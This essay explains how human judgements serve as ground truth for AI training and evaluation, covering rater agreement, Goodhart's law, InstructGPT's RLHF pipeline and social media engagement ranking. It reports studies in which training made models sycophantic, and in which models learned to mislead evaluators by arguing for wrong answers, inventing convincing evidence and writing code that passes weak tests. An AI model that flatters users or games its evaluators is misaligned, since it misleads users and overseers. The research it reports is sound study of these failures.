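# Human judgement as ground truth for AI systems, and how engagement incentives distort it

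## What ground truth means and what people do for AI systems

In machine learning, ground truth means the reference answers or judgements that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system. An instrument can supply them, as when a laser measures a distance that a camera system has to estimate. People supply them for essays, translations, medical advice and most of what a chatbot writes. Raters (also called labellers or annotators) label, compare or score the material, and software turns their judgements into numbers.

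Grading two answers to a medical question is typical of this work. On MOOVE, a platform for evaluating medical AI, a clinician reads a case and two AI-written answers, without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. The clinician also scores each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 of these choices from at least 736 clinicians.

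A choice like this has three uses. The first is training, where a developer uses thousands of choices to build a reward model, which learns to predict how highly people would rate an output and scores the system's attempts during training. The second is evaluation, where a hospital deciding which finished system to buy can count how often people prefer each one. The third is correcting a system in use, as when a doctor makes much the same judgement about an AI draft before a patient sees it. The effect of a bad judgement differs between them. In training, the system may repeat the mistake in every similar answer it writes afterwards. In evaluation, other people's choices may cancel it out. In the clinic, the mistake reaches one patient, with no other judgements to offset it.

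A doctor's preference for one answer over another is a proxy for safety, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one actually wants. Elhassan and colleagues compared clinicians' choices with the same clinicians' scores. In 46.0% of votes, the chosen answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, with 42% tied and only 4.0% strictly lower. Two harmless answers should tie, and the doctor then has to choose between them for some other reason. So the clinicians rarely chose the more dangerous answer, but their choices very often gave no information about safety. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, although doctors may reasonably want clarity and completeness.

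### From aerial photographs to training data

The oldest recorded use of "ground truth", in a poem of 1833, meant a fundamental truth. The technical sense came from observing land from the air. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, found it in American military reconnaissance papers from early 1964, one of which defined it in a footnote as determining the actual state of the ground in support of airborne sensors. Another paper, a few weeks older, used the term without explanation, so it was probably already in use. To collect ground truth, people at a site took photographs, described the targets and noted the weather while an aircraft recorded the site from above.

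As early as 1972, Roger Hoffer complained in a report for NASA that mistakes in collection sometimes made "ground truth" false, and he preferred to speak of surface observations. Woodhouse wants to drop the term because in measurement theory such data are only an "accepted reference value", which someone has reason to think is more certain than the measurement being tested. But the term is widely used in other fields. Woodhouse counted about 22,000 articles in computer science and engineering that used it, compared with about 6,000 in remote sensing.

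When the term "ground truth" moved from satellite imaging to AI, it no longer always referred to something people could check by looking. Someone can drive to a field and see whether it holds wheat. There is no similar way to check whether a medical answer is good, so people usually rely on another expert's opinion.

Treating that substitute as perfect can distort a system's measured accuracy. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) notes that analysts who assess maps usually assume the reference data are 100% correct, and that errors in those data can make a system's apparent accuracy differ greatly from its real accuracy. Suppose the reference labels for a yes-or-no question are right 90% of the time, a system is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They match when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so the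 system scores 86%. The score is below 95% because the system is marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with the reference. A system that reproduced every reference label, including the mistakes, would score 100% but be right only 90% of the time.

In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) go further and argue that people construct every ground truth through choices, even when the data come from instruments. Someone decides what the problem is, whose expertise counts, which categories exist and what to do with unclear cases, and different decisions would have produced different reference data. Their best example is a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, which reached 74% accuracy. Investigators then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes and trained a new classifier, which reached 92%. The second model is not necessarily better, because merging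 two classes removes every possible confusion between them. The people choosing a rover's landing site have to decide whether five classes are enough.

Choices like these also become invisible. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its creators labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, which is a sensible precaution for anyone deciding what to eat, but nobody can now tell from the data which ones were unknown.

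Some researchers would object that good datasets represent natural facts and are not constructed. Högberg and colleagues reply that anyone who goes through the steps of making a dataset will find points where its makers could have chosen differently. That seems right, but it doesn't make all labels equally good. The makers' choices determine which question the labels answer, and once the categories are fixed, a label can be wrong, since a death cap, for example, is poisonous whoever labels it.

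### The kinds of human signal

One of those choices is what to ask people for. The medical question could yield any of the following.

| Signal | What the person does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Marks an answer correct or incorrect | How wrong it is, and why |
| Demonstration | Writes the answer a good system should give | Other answers that would do as well |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers | Whether either is fit to use |
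| Rubric | Writes a list of criteria and checks the answer against each | Anything the list does not mention |
| Vote | Approves or picks an answer, as one of many members of the public | Whether the voters could judge the content |
| Behaviour | Clicks, reads on, copies the text, comes back | The reason |

The first five are deliberate judgements, while behaviour is a by-product of use. Companies that treat this engagement as a measure of preference make an inference the user never agreed to.

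The choice of signal can change the result even when the raters and the answers stay the same. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers from AMIE, a medical AI system, with reference answers by the doctors who had written up the cases. They preferred AMIE's answers in 52.7% of pairs, which is close to an even split. But when the same doctors graded both sets of answers on five criteria, AMIE scored clearly higher on all of them. For example, they judged its proposed investigations appropriate 88.7% of the time, against 56.0% for the human answers.

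Preferences also varied with the judges' seniority. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred AMIE in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%. A developer who hires residents to produce reference judgements will get a different ground truth from one who hires consultants. Seniority is a reason to trust the consultants, but we can't tell from the percentages alone whether they were right.

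### Measuring agreement

When developers have no outside fact to check answers against, they usually check whether raters agree with each other. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. In *MedSonor* (2026), an evaluation of medical AI that uses clinical audio, six physicians compared answers from different systems. The two attending physicians agreed 52.9% of the time and the residents 59.8%. These figures are rough, because only 18 comparisons went to all six physicians, but they are well short of consensus.

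How far, exactly, depends on how often the raters would have matched by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Suppose two raters read the same 100 answers. Each marks 60 of them good and 40 bad, and they agree on 80. Now imagine that neither had read anything, and that each had handed out "good" at random 60% of the time. Both would say "good" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the answers and both would say "bad" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes 0.52 agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

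kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it easier to think in terms of disagreement. The two raters disagreed on 20 answers, compared with the 48 expected by chance. That is about 42% of the expected disagreement, and 1 − 0.42 gives the same kappa as before, 0.58.

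Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one of the answers is rare. In *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot what biases a news reader, two annotators looked for signs of the bandwagon effect, the pull of what many other people think. One annotator marked it in three of 50 articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, or 90%, but kappa was only 0.23, because two people who nearly always say "absent" will agree 87% of the time by chance. The counts imply that both saw the effect in only one article, so the 90% greatly overstates how well they agreed on when it was present. But a kappa that depends on half a dozen articles is also imprecise, and no single cut-off for a "good" kappa works across tasks.

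### Raters who agree and are wrong

None of these formulas accounts for whether the ratings are correct. Suppose that ten of the 100 answers are excellently written but recommend ten times the right dose. If neither rater checks doses, both mark all ten good, and those ratings count as agreements. Adding a third and fourth rater who don't check doses either only makes the result look more reliable.

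Expertise does not reliably protect against this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The experimenters had faded a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Two of these radiologists picked at random would agree about the gorilla 71% of the time, and in 97% of those agreements both would have missed it.

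Finding gorillas is not part of a radiologist's job, so the example applies to things raters are not looking for. More experience may not help much with those. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes an online survey in which 34 of 699 anaesthesiologists and residents reported a gorilla in a chest X-ray. Experienced and inexperienced respondents differed little, but so few noticed the gorilla that a modest difference could have gone undetected.

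Instructions can also omit something important, and then everyone who follows them misses it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI answers to medical questions, inserted one clinical error into each, and scored both versions against the same rubric. Across three medical benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. In their opening example, a dose a hundred times too high leaves the score essentially unchanged. The clinicians who reviewed a sample of the errors agreed strongly that wrong doses can change treatment, so ignorance does not explain the omission. Rubric writers cannot easily list in advance every number an answer might get wrong. Replacing the human grader with an AI judge, a language model that applies the same rubric, does not add the missing criterion.

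*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes platforms where raters risk losing pay if they depart from the expected answer. Agreement obtained this way is weak evidence of what the raters think. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with AI in education, adds that high agreement may only reflect rules of thumb that the annotators share. Even so, annotation teams consistently use agreement as their main check on quality, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026). Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that the judgement would come out the same again. Validity, meaning that the judgement measures what the developer wanted, requires other evidence, such as a lab result or a patient's later outcome.

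### What disagreement can mean

Some disagreement between raters is error. For example, a tired rater misreads a dose and would answer differently the next day. Giving the same rater the same item again a few weeks later would expose this, but *Data Annotation as Measurement* finds that teams rarely do so. Extra raters help a good deal with such errors. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

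No amount of rechecking would resolve other disagreements. Munir and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did because they wanted to protect their neighbourhoods. A majority vote there would mainly reflect how many students the researchers hired. In *BAIT*, one annotator marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. They seem to have differed over how strong a cue must be to count, so neither was necessarily careless.

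A good part of physicians' disagreement about AI answers may come from the question itself. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether an AI answer met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Little of this was due to some physicians grading more harshly than others, since the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect.

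One plausible explanation for that surprising last result is that doctors know how to respond to a question with no settled medical answer, but when a question omits the patient's age or current drugs, each doctor pictures a different patient. If so, a developer would do better to add the missing details to the question than to hire more physicians. The finding should be treated with caution, since missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in grades and over 80% stayed unexplained. Each physician also graded a given case only once, so the data don't show whether a grade was the physician's settled view or a mistake.

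Averaging people's judgements is the right way to handle careless mistakes, but it does little to fix a vague question. When people hold different views, a developer has to either preserve the range of opinions or state openly whose view the system will follow.

### When a proxy becomes a target

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The British economist Charles Goodhart set out the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy.

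Suppose, as a simplified example, that doctors rate answers mainly on correctness but slightly favour long ones. Among answers that weren't written to earn high ratings, correctness varies a lot and length only a little, so the ratings track correctness well. If an AI system is then trained to maximise the ratings, it adds two paragraphs to every answer, right or wrong, because that is easier than getting a rare diagnosis right. Ratings go up, but correctness may not, and the ratings become a worse guide to correctness than they were before training.

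Elhassan and colleagues found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. They didn't train a system on the votes, so their data show a pattern that training could exploit, but not the resulting harm. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence of such harm from work in which training against rubric scores made answers more complete but less factual.

A proxy can therefore be good enough for one job and too weak for another. Clinicians' preferences may rank two finished systems reasonably well but still be a poor target for optimisation, because optimising for them pushes a system towards the cases where preference and quality differ. If the judgements come from users whose return visits earn a company money, the company has a reason to keep optimising for those judgements even after doing so stops serving the users.

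### Checks that run without a rater

For some tasks, developers can avoid asking for ratings by using a verifiable reward, which is a training signal computed by an automatic check. For example, a unit test runs a program and compares the output with the expected result, and a proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from what came before. Because no person scores each output, a system can make millions of attempts, and padding an answer with confident paragraphs doesn't increase the reward.

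People still choose the check. Suppose a developer wants a program to calculate drug doses from body weight and writes twenty tests, all for adults. A program that overdoses infants can pass all twenty. So can one that merely stores the expected answers, which is another example of Goodhart's law, with a test in place of a rating. Proof checkers are much harder to fool, but they only verify a proof of the formal statement they are given, and someone had to decide that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

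A script can mark a multiple-choice medical exam against an answer key that experts wrote, but many tasks can't be checked this way. Farrow and colleagues point out that the open-ended questions people really ask often have no verifiable answer, which is why medical evaluation came to depend on clinicians, rubrics and AI judges.

Högberg and colleagues mention the puzzle that developers use human judgements as the reference for systems they hope will surpass those same humans. This is most puzzling when the judgement is only evidence of some other fact. A doctor's opinion that a dose is safe is evidence about what the drug does in the body, so a system that is more accurate about pharmacology than the doctor will be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees. A patient's report that an explanation addressed her worry is different, because the explanation was partly meant to address that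 worry, and more medical information does not give a system more authority on it than she has. Deciding whether a hospital should act on an AI system's advice is a third kind of case, because someone has to answer for the decision. AI systems now outperform most people on many tasks, which raises the question of which tasks still need a human reference and why.

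## How hired raters trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT was a family of language models that OpenAI presented in March 2022, several months before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI built the models from GPT-3, which it had trained to predict the next word in internet text. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often didn't do what people asked. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the judgements of hired raters to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which did write the story. Most later chatbots have gone through some version of the same training.

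### The contractors and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. To screen candidates, it measured how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and it graded the answers they wrote to sensitive requests. It also asked them for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

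Candidates therefore had to share the researchers' judgement to some extent before contributing their own. This screening doesn't seem to have inflated agreement among those who passed. The chosen raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while an unscreened group from the same companies agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if we ignore ties.

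OpenAI told the raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and its researchers answered questions about doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The three aims can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness first when it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because Ouyang and colleagues say those were what they really cared about.

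The researchers acknowledged that these raters did not represent users in general. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Almost all the training text was in English. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to guess what someone else had wanted. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one rater judge each comparison, so the data mostly can't show where a second rater would have disagreed.

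### From demonstrations to a reward model

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations, which were answers that the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.

Next came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers, most of which came from the fine-tuned model. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields many preference comparisons. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

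P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change these chances. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Suppose raters choose between an agreeable answer, which goes along with what the user believes, and a blunter one that corrects the user. If 60% pick the agreeable answer, the best-fitting gap is the one at which the formula gives 0.6. That gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

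On new comparisons, OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of raters who had supplied training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. Two raters agreed only 72.6% of the time, so a reward model was nearly as good a guide to a rater's choice as another rater would have been. But a single score doesn't show whether raters are unsure or divided. A 60–40 split could mean that every rater wavers but leans slightly towards the agreeable answer, or that six in ten firmly want agreement and four in ten firmly want the correction. The difference between the two answers' scores is 0.405 in both cases.

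### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the last stage, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters. The language model writes answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without any restraint, this would soon run into Goodhart's law. The reward model learned from answers written by earlier versions of the language model, so its scores for very different text may be unreliable.

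OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For prompts x and the model's own answers y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so making an answer ten times as likely as it was in the starting model lowers its reward by 0.02 × ln(10), or about 0.046 points, which is small next to a gap of 0.405. In the main InstructGPT models, OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because models trained on the reward alone got worse at some standard language tasks.

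The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT also made things up less often, 21% of the time compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still made simple mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it suggested several reasons without pointing out that the premise was false.

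### How training amplifies a small preference

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out. The optimal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two answers this gives:

final odds = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

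The agreeable answer's reward is 0.405 higher than the correction's. If the penalty weight is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the optimal model's odds of agreeing with the user are exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the power of 10). It agrees 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the correction. Even if the starting model had agreed only one time in ten, the optimal model would favour agreement by more than 6 to 1.

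The penalty weight greatly affects how closely the model matches the raters' preferences. With a weight of 1 and equal starting odds, the model would reproduce the raters' 60–40 split, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows. With InstructGPT's weight of 0.02, the formula gives odds of more than 600 million to 1, so the penalty alone would not have kept the model near the raters' split. Real training stops well short of those odds because PPO only approximates the optimum and OpenAI ended its runs after 256,000 practice answers.

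Amplifying the raters' majority preference can improve a model. If the answer that 60% of raters prefer is correct, a developer wants the model to give it nearly every time, and this is one way a model can become more reliable than the individual raters. But training amplifies a preference for flattery in the same way.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user's message conveys. Under light optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones when the user is wrong. Under stronger optimisation, the highest rewards matter more, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough even if corrections do better on average. The starting model also has to vary somewhat in whether it agrees, because a model that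 almost never agrees with false beliefs produces few agreeing answers to reinforce. In their experiments, rewards often favoured either agreement or correction, and this shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

### Confident answers and factual errors

Whether amplification helps therefore depends on what raters notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of AI outputs and another group check the same outputs for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

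The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and themselves checked a sample of the outputs. The raters marked factual errors in 2.2% of assertive answers and 7.1% of cautious ones, while the researchers marked them in 24.6% and 12.5%. So the researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the raters found them less than a third as often.

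The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are imperfect, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither problem easily explains a gap this large. Lack of time may explain much of it. Raters were told to look facts up, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for every kind of error on the list.

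Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, so a reward model would probably learn to favour them. Instructions to raters can have the opposite effect. OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately.

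### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used real training data to look for signs that raters preferred answers that agreed with the user. They took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices.

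Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula above turns a 56–44 split into odds of about 11 to 1.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the choice between flattery and truth directly, using 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared two answers to each misconception, a persuasive one that agreed with it and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the explanation in 45% of the hardest cases. The crowdworkers didn't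 hold the misconceptions, and people who do may well be harder to persuade.

Some of this apparent preference for agreement is sensible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

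The comparisons may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and in the other five it fell or stayed the same.

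This is good evidence that raters' comparisons don't cause all sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, though further training increased some forms of it. But the open models learned directly from pairs of answers, without InstructGPT's separate reward model, so they aren't a test of OpenAI's method. Some also had little room to get worse. One already sided with users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training. And if the problem starts with the example answers used in fine-tuning, human choices still matter, because developers decide which examples to include.

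### Training that makes mistakes harder to see

If raters overlook certain mistakes, training a model to win their approval could make its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects people's accuracy on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

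The researchers trained the reading models against two reward models, both learned from human judgements. They had too little human data to do this for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which resembled the checks the students wrote.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
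|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models were barely more accurate. In the second reading set-up, evaluators got 58.5% of yes-or-no judgements wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

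The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs, so laziness doesn't explain this. The answers had changed. After training, the models answering reading questions argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming models wrote code that was harder to read but passed every test the students thought of. In one case, a trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

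The most informative part of the study is a control in which the researchers rewarded actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards and the time limits were tight, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings. But ordinary raters work under time limits too, and a developer who relied on raters' approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

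### Whether a rating measures a preference

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that they often don't, and that rating is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have studied for sixty years. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. Many people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form a view on the spot, which can depend on the wording, as when a treatment sounds better with a 90% survival rate than with a 10% death rate.

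Raters can also understand the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may answer consistently, so asking the same rater again would not reveal the difference.

The researchers checked how stable ratings are by looking for cases where the same person had rated similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of 683 pairs. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, one person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a zero to a reworded version.

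Averaging would remove most of these errors if they were random. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out these raters would produce a better reward model.

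They accept that the standard view, in which ratings reflect stable preferences, holds to varying degrees. It works reasonably well when raters understand the question in the same way, already have settled views, and use an interface that records those views accurately. Many tasks with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions. Raters can easily choose a story about a frog over a list of story assignments, for example, which helps to explain why InstructGPT improved so much. The conditions are more likely to fail for political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice.

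The researchers doubt that inattentive raters explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and the type of content. They suggest that developers repeat a small share of items, reword some of them, and check which judgements stay the same before training on them. That seems worth the cost, particularly when only one rater judges most comparisons.

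### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers have since used AI to make some of the comparisons. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a short list of written principles, called a constitution. A model then compares pairs of answers against the same principles, and its choices replace those of raters in training the reward model. Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic used AI judgements of harmlessness for Claude 2 but still used human judgements of helpfulness.

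A written instruction can correct an AI judge without any new ratings. When the same researchers added a request for truthful answers to the input of Claude 2's reward model, it selected less sycophantic answers. But the instruction did not give the model knowledge it lacked. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers had the ordinary reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, and about 75% of the answers it picked still supported the misconception. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. Building such a judge requires a person or reliable evidence to establish what is true.

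Shapira and colleagues propose a different fix, which subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic.

Adding rewards from automatic checks doesn't remove the need to test for flattery either. Two of the open models that Yang and colleagues tested were trained further with such rewards. One, OLMo 3, sided with users' opinions 81.8% of the time before this training and 93.5% after it, although most of the other scores changed much less.

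People still supply preferences for safety training, personalisation and evaluation, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. Ordinary users now also cast votes that feed into the reward, and experts write rubrics. Someone also has to write the principles that an AI judge applies. OpenAI's instructions to its contractors already included guidance of this kind, since they specified whether to prioritise helpfulness or truthfulness when the two conflicted.

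Whoever makes these decisions may have interests that differ from the user's. InstructGPT's prompts came from businesses and developers building products on OpenAI's models. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues warned that such a customer might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

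## How social media feeds treated engagement as preference

Social media companies had already been ranking posts by users' behaviour for years when Ouyang and colleagues warned about customers who might want to maximise time on a platform. A feed has far more posts to choose from than anyone can read, and no company could hire raters to judge every post for every user. Companies instead record what users do and treat engagement as evidence of what each person wants to see. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference, and one that the person reports when asked a stated preference.

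### Predict, weight and sort

Facebook (2021) explained its ranking system using an imaginary user called Juan. When Juan opens the app, the software gathers the posts that his friends, groups and pages have made since his last visit, along with some older ones he hasn't seen. The average user has more than 1,000 of these posts a day. A small model narrows them to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely Juan is to like, comment on or share each post, using information such as the type of post and how often he interacts with its author.

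The software combines these predictions into a single score:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight that the company gives to that action. The software sorts the posts by V and then adjusts the order for variety, so that Juan doesn't get one video after another.

Suppose a comment has 30 times the weight of a like. If Juan has a 40% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it, the photo scores 0.40 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.70. If he has a 5% chance of liking an article about abortion and a 4% chance of commenting on it, the article scores 0.05 + 30 × 0.04 = 1.25. The feed ranks the article first, although Juan is eight times as likely to like the photo. The article would get the same score whether his comment were a thank-you or an insult.

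Facebook can check its predictions against Juan's later behaviour, but whether a comment deserves 30 times the weight of a like is a value judgement that someone at the company has to make. Facebook said that it surveyed people about which interactions they found meaningful and used the answers to help set the weights.

Twitter's weights, which became public in 2023, also strongly favoured conversation. Taken at face value, they made a reply worth 27 retweets and a retweet worth two likes, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The platform, since renamed X, now predicts engagement with a model based on Grok, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions.

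### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that its News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over articles and videos from publishers. He said research had found that interacting with people was better for well-being than passive viewing, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company called its new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The change was at least partly an attempt to replace a poor proxy for what was good for users with a better one.

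Facebook also had a business motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave. To measure whether the change was working, Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then adjusted the points with multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to an internal note obtained by CNN Business, staff built the first version in just over a month, although a spokeswoman said considerable research and testing had gone into it.

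The change largely worked by the company's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

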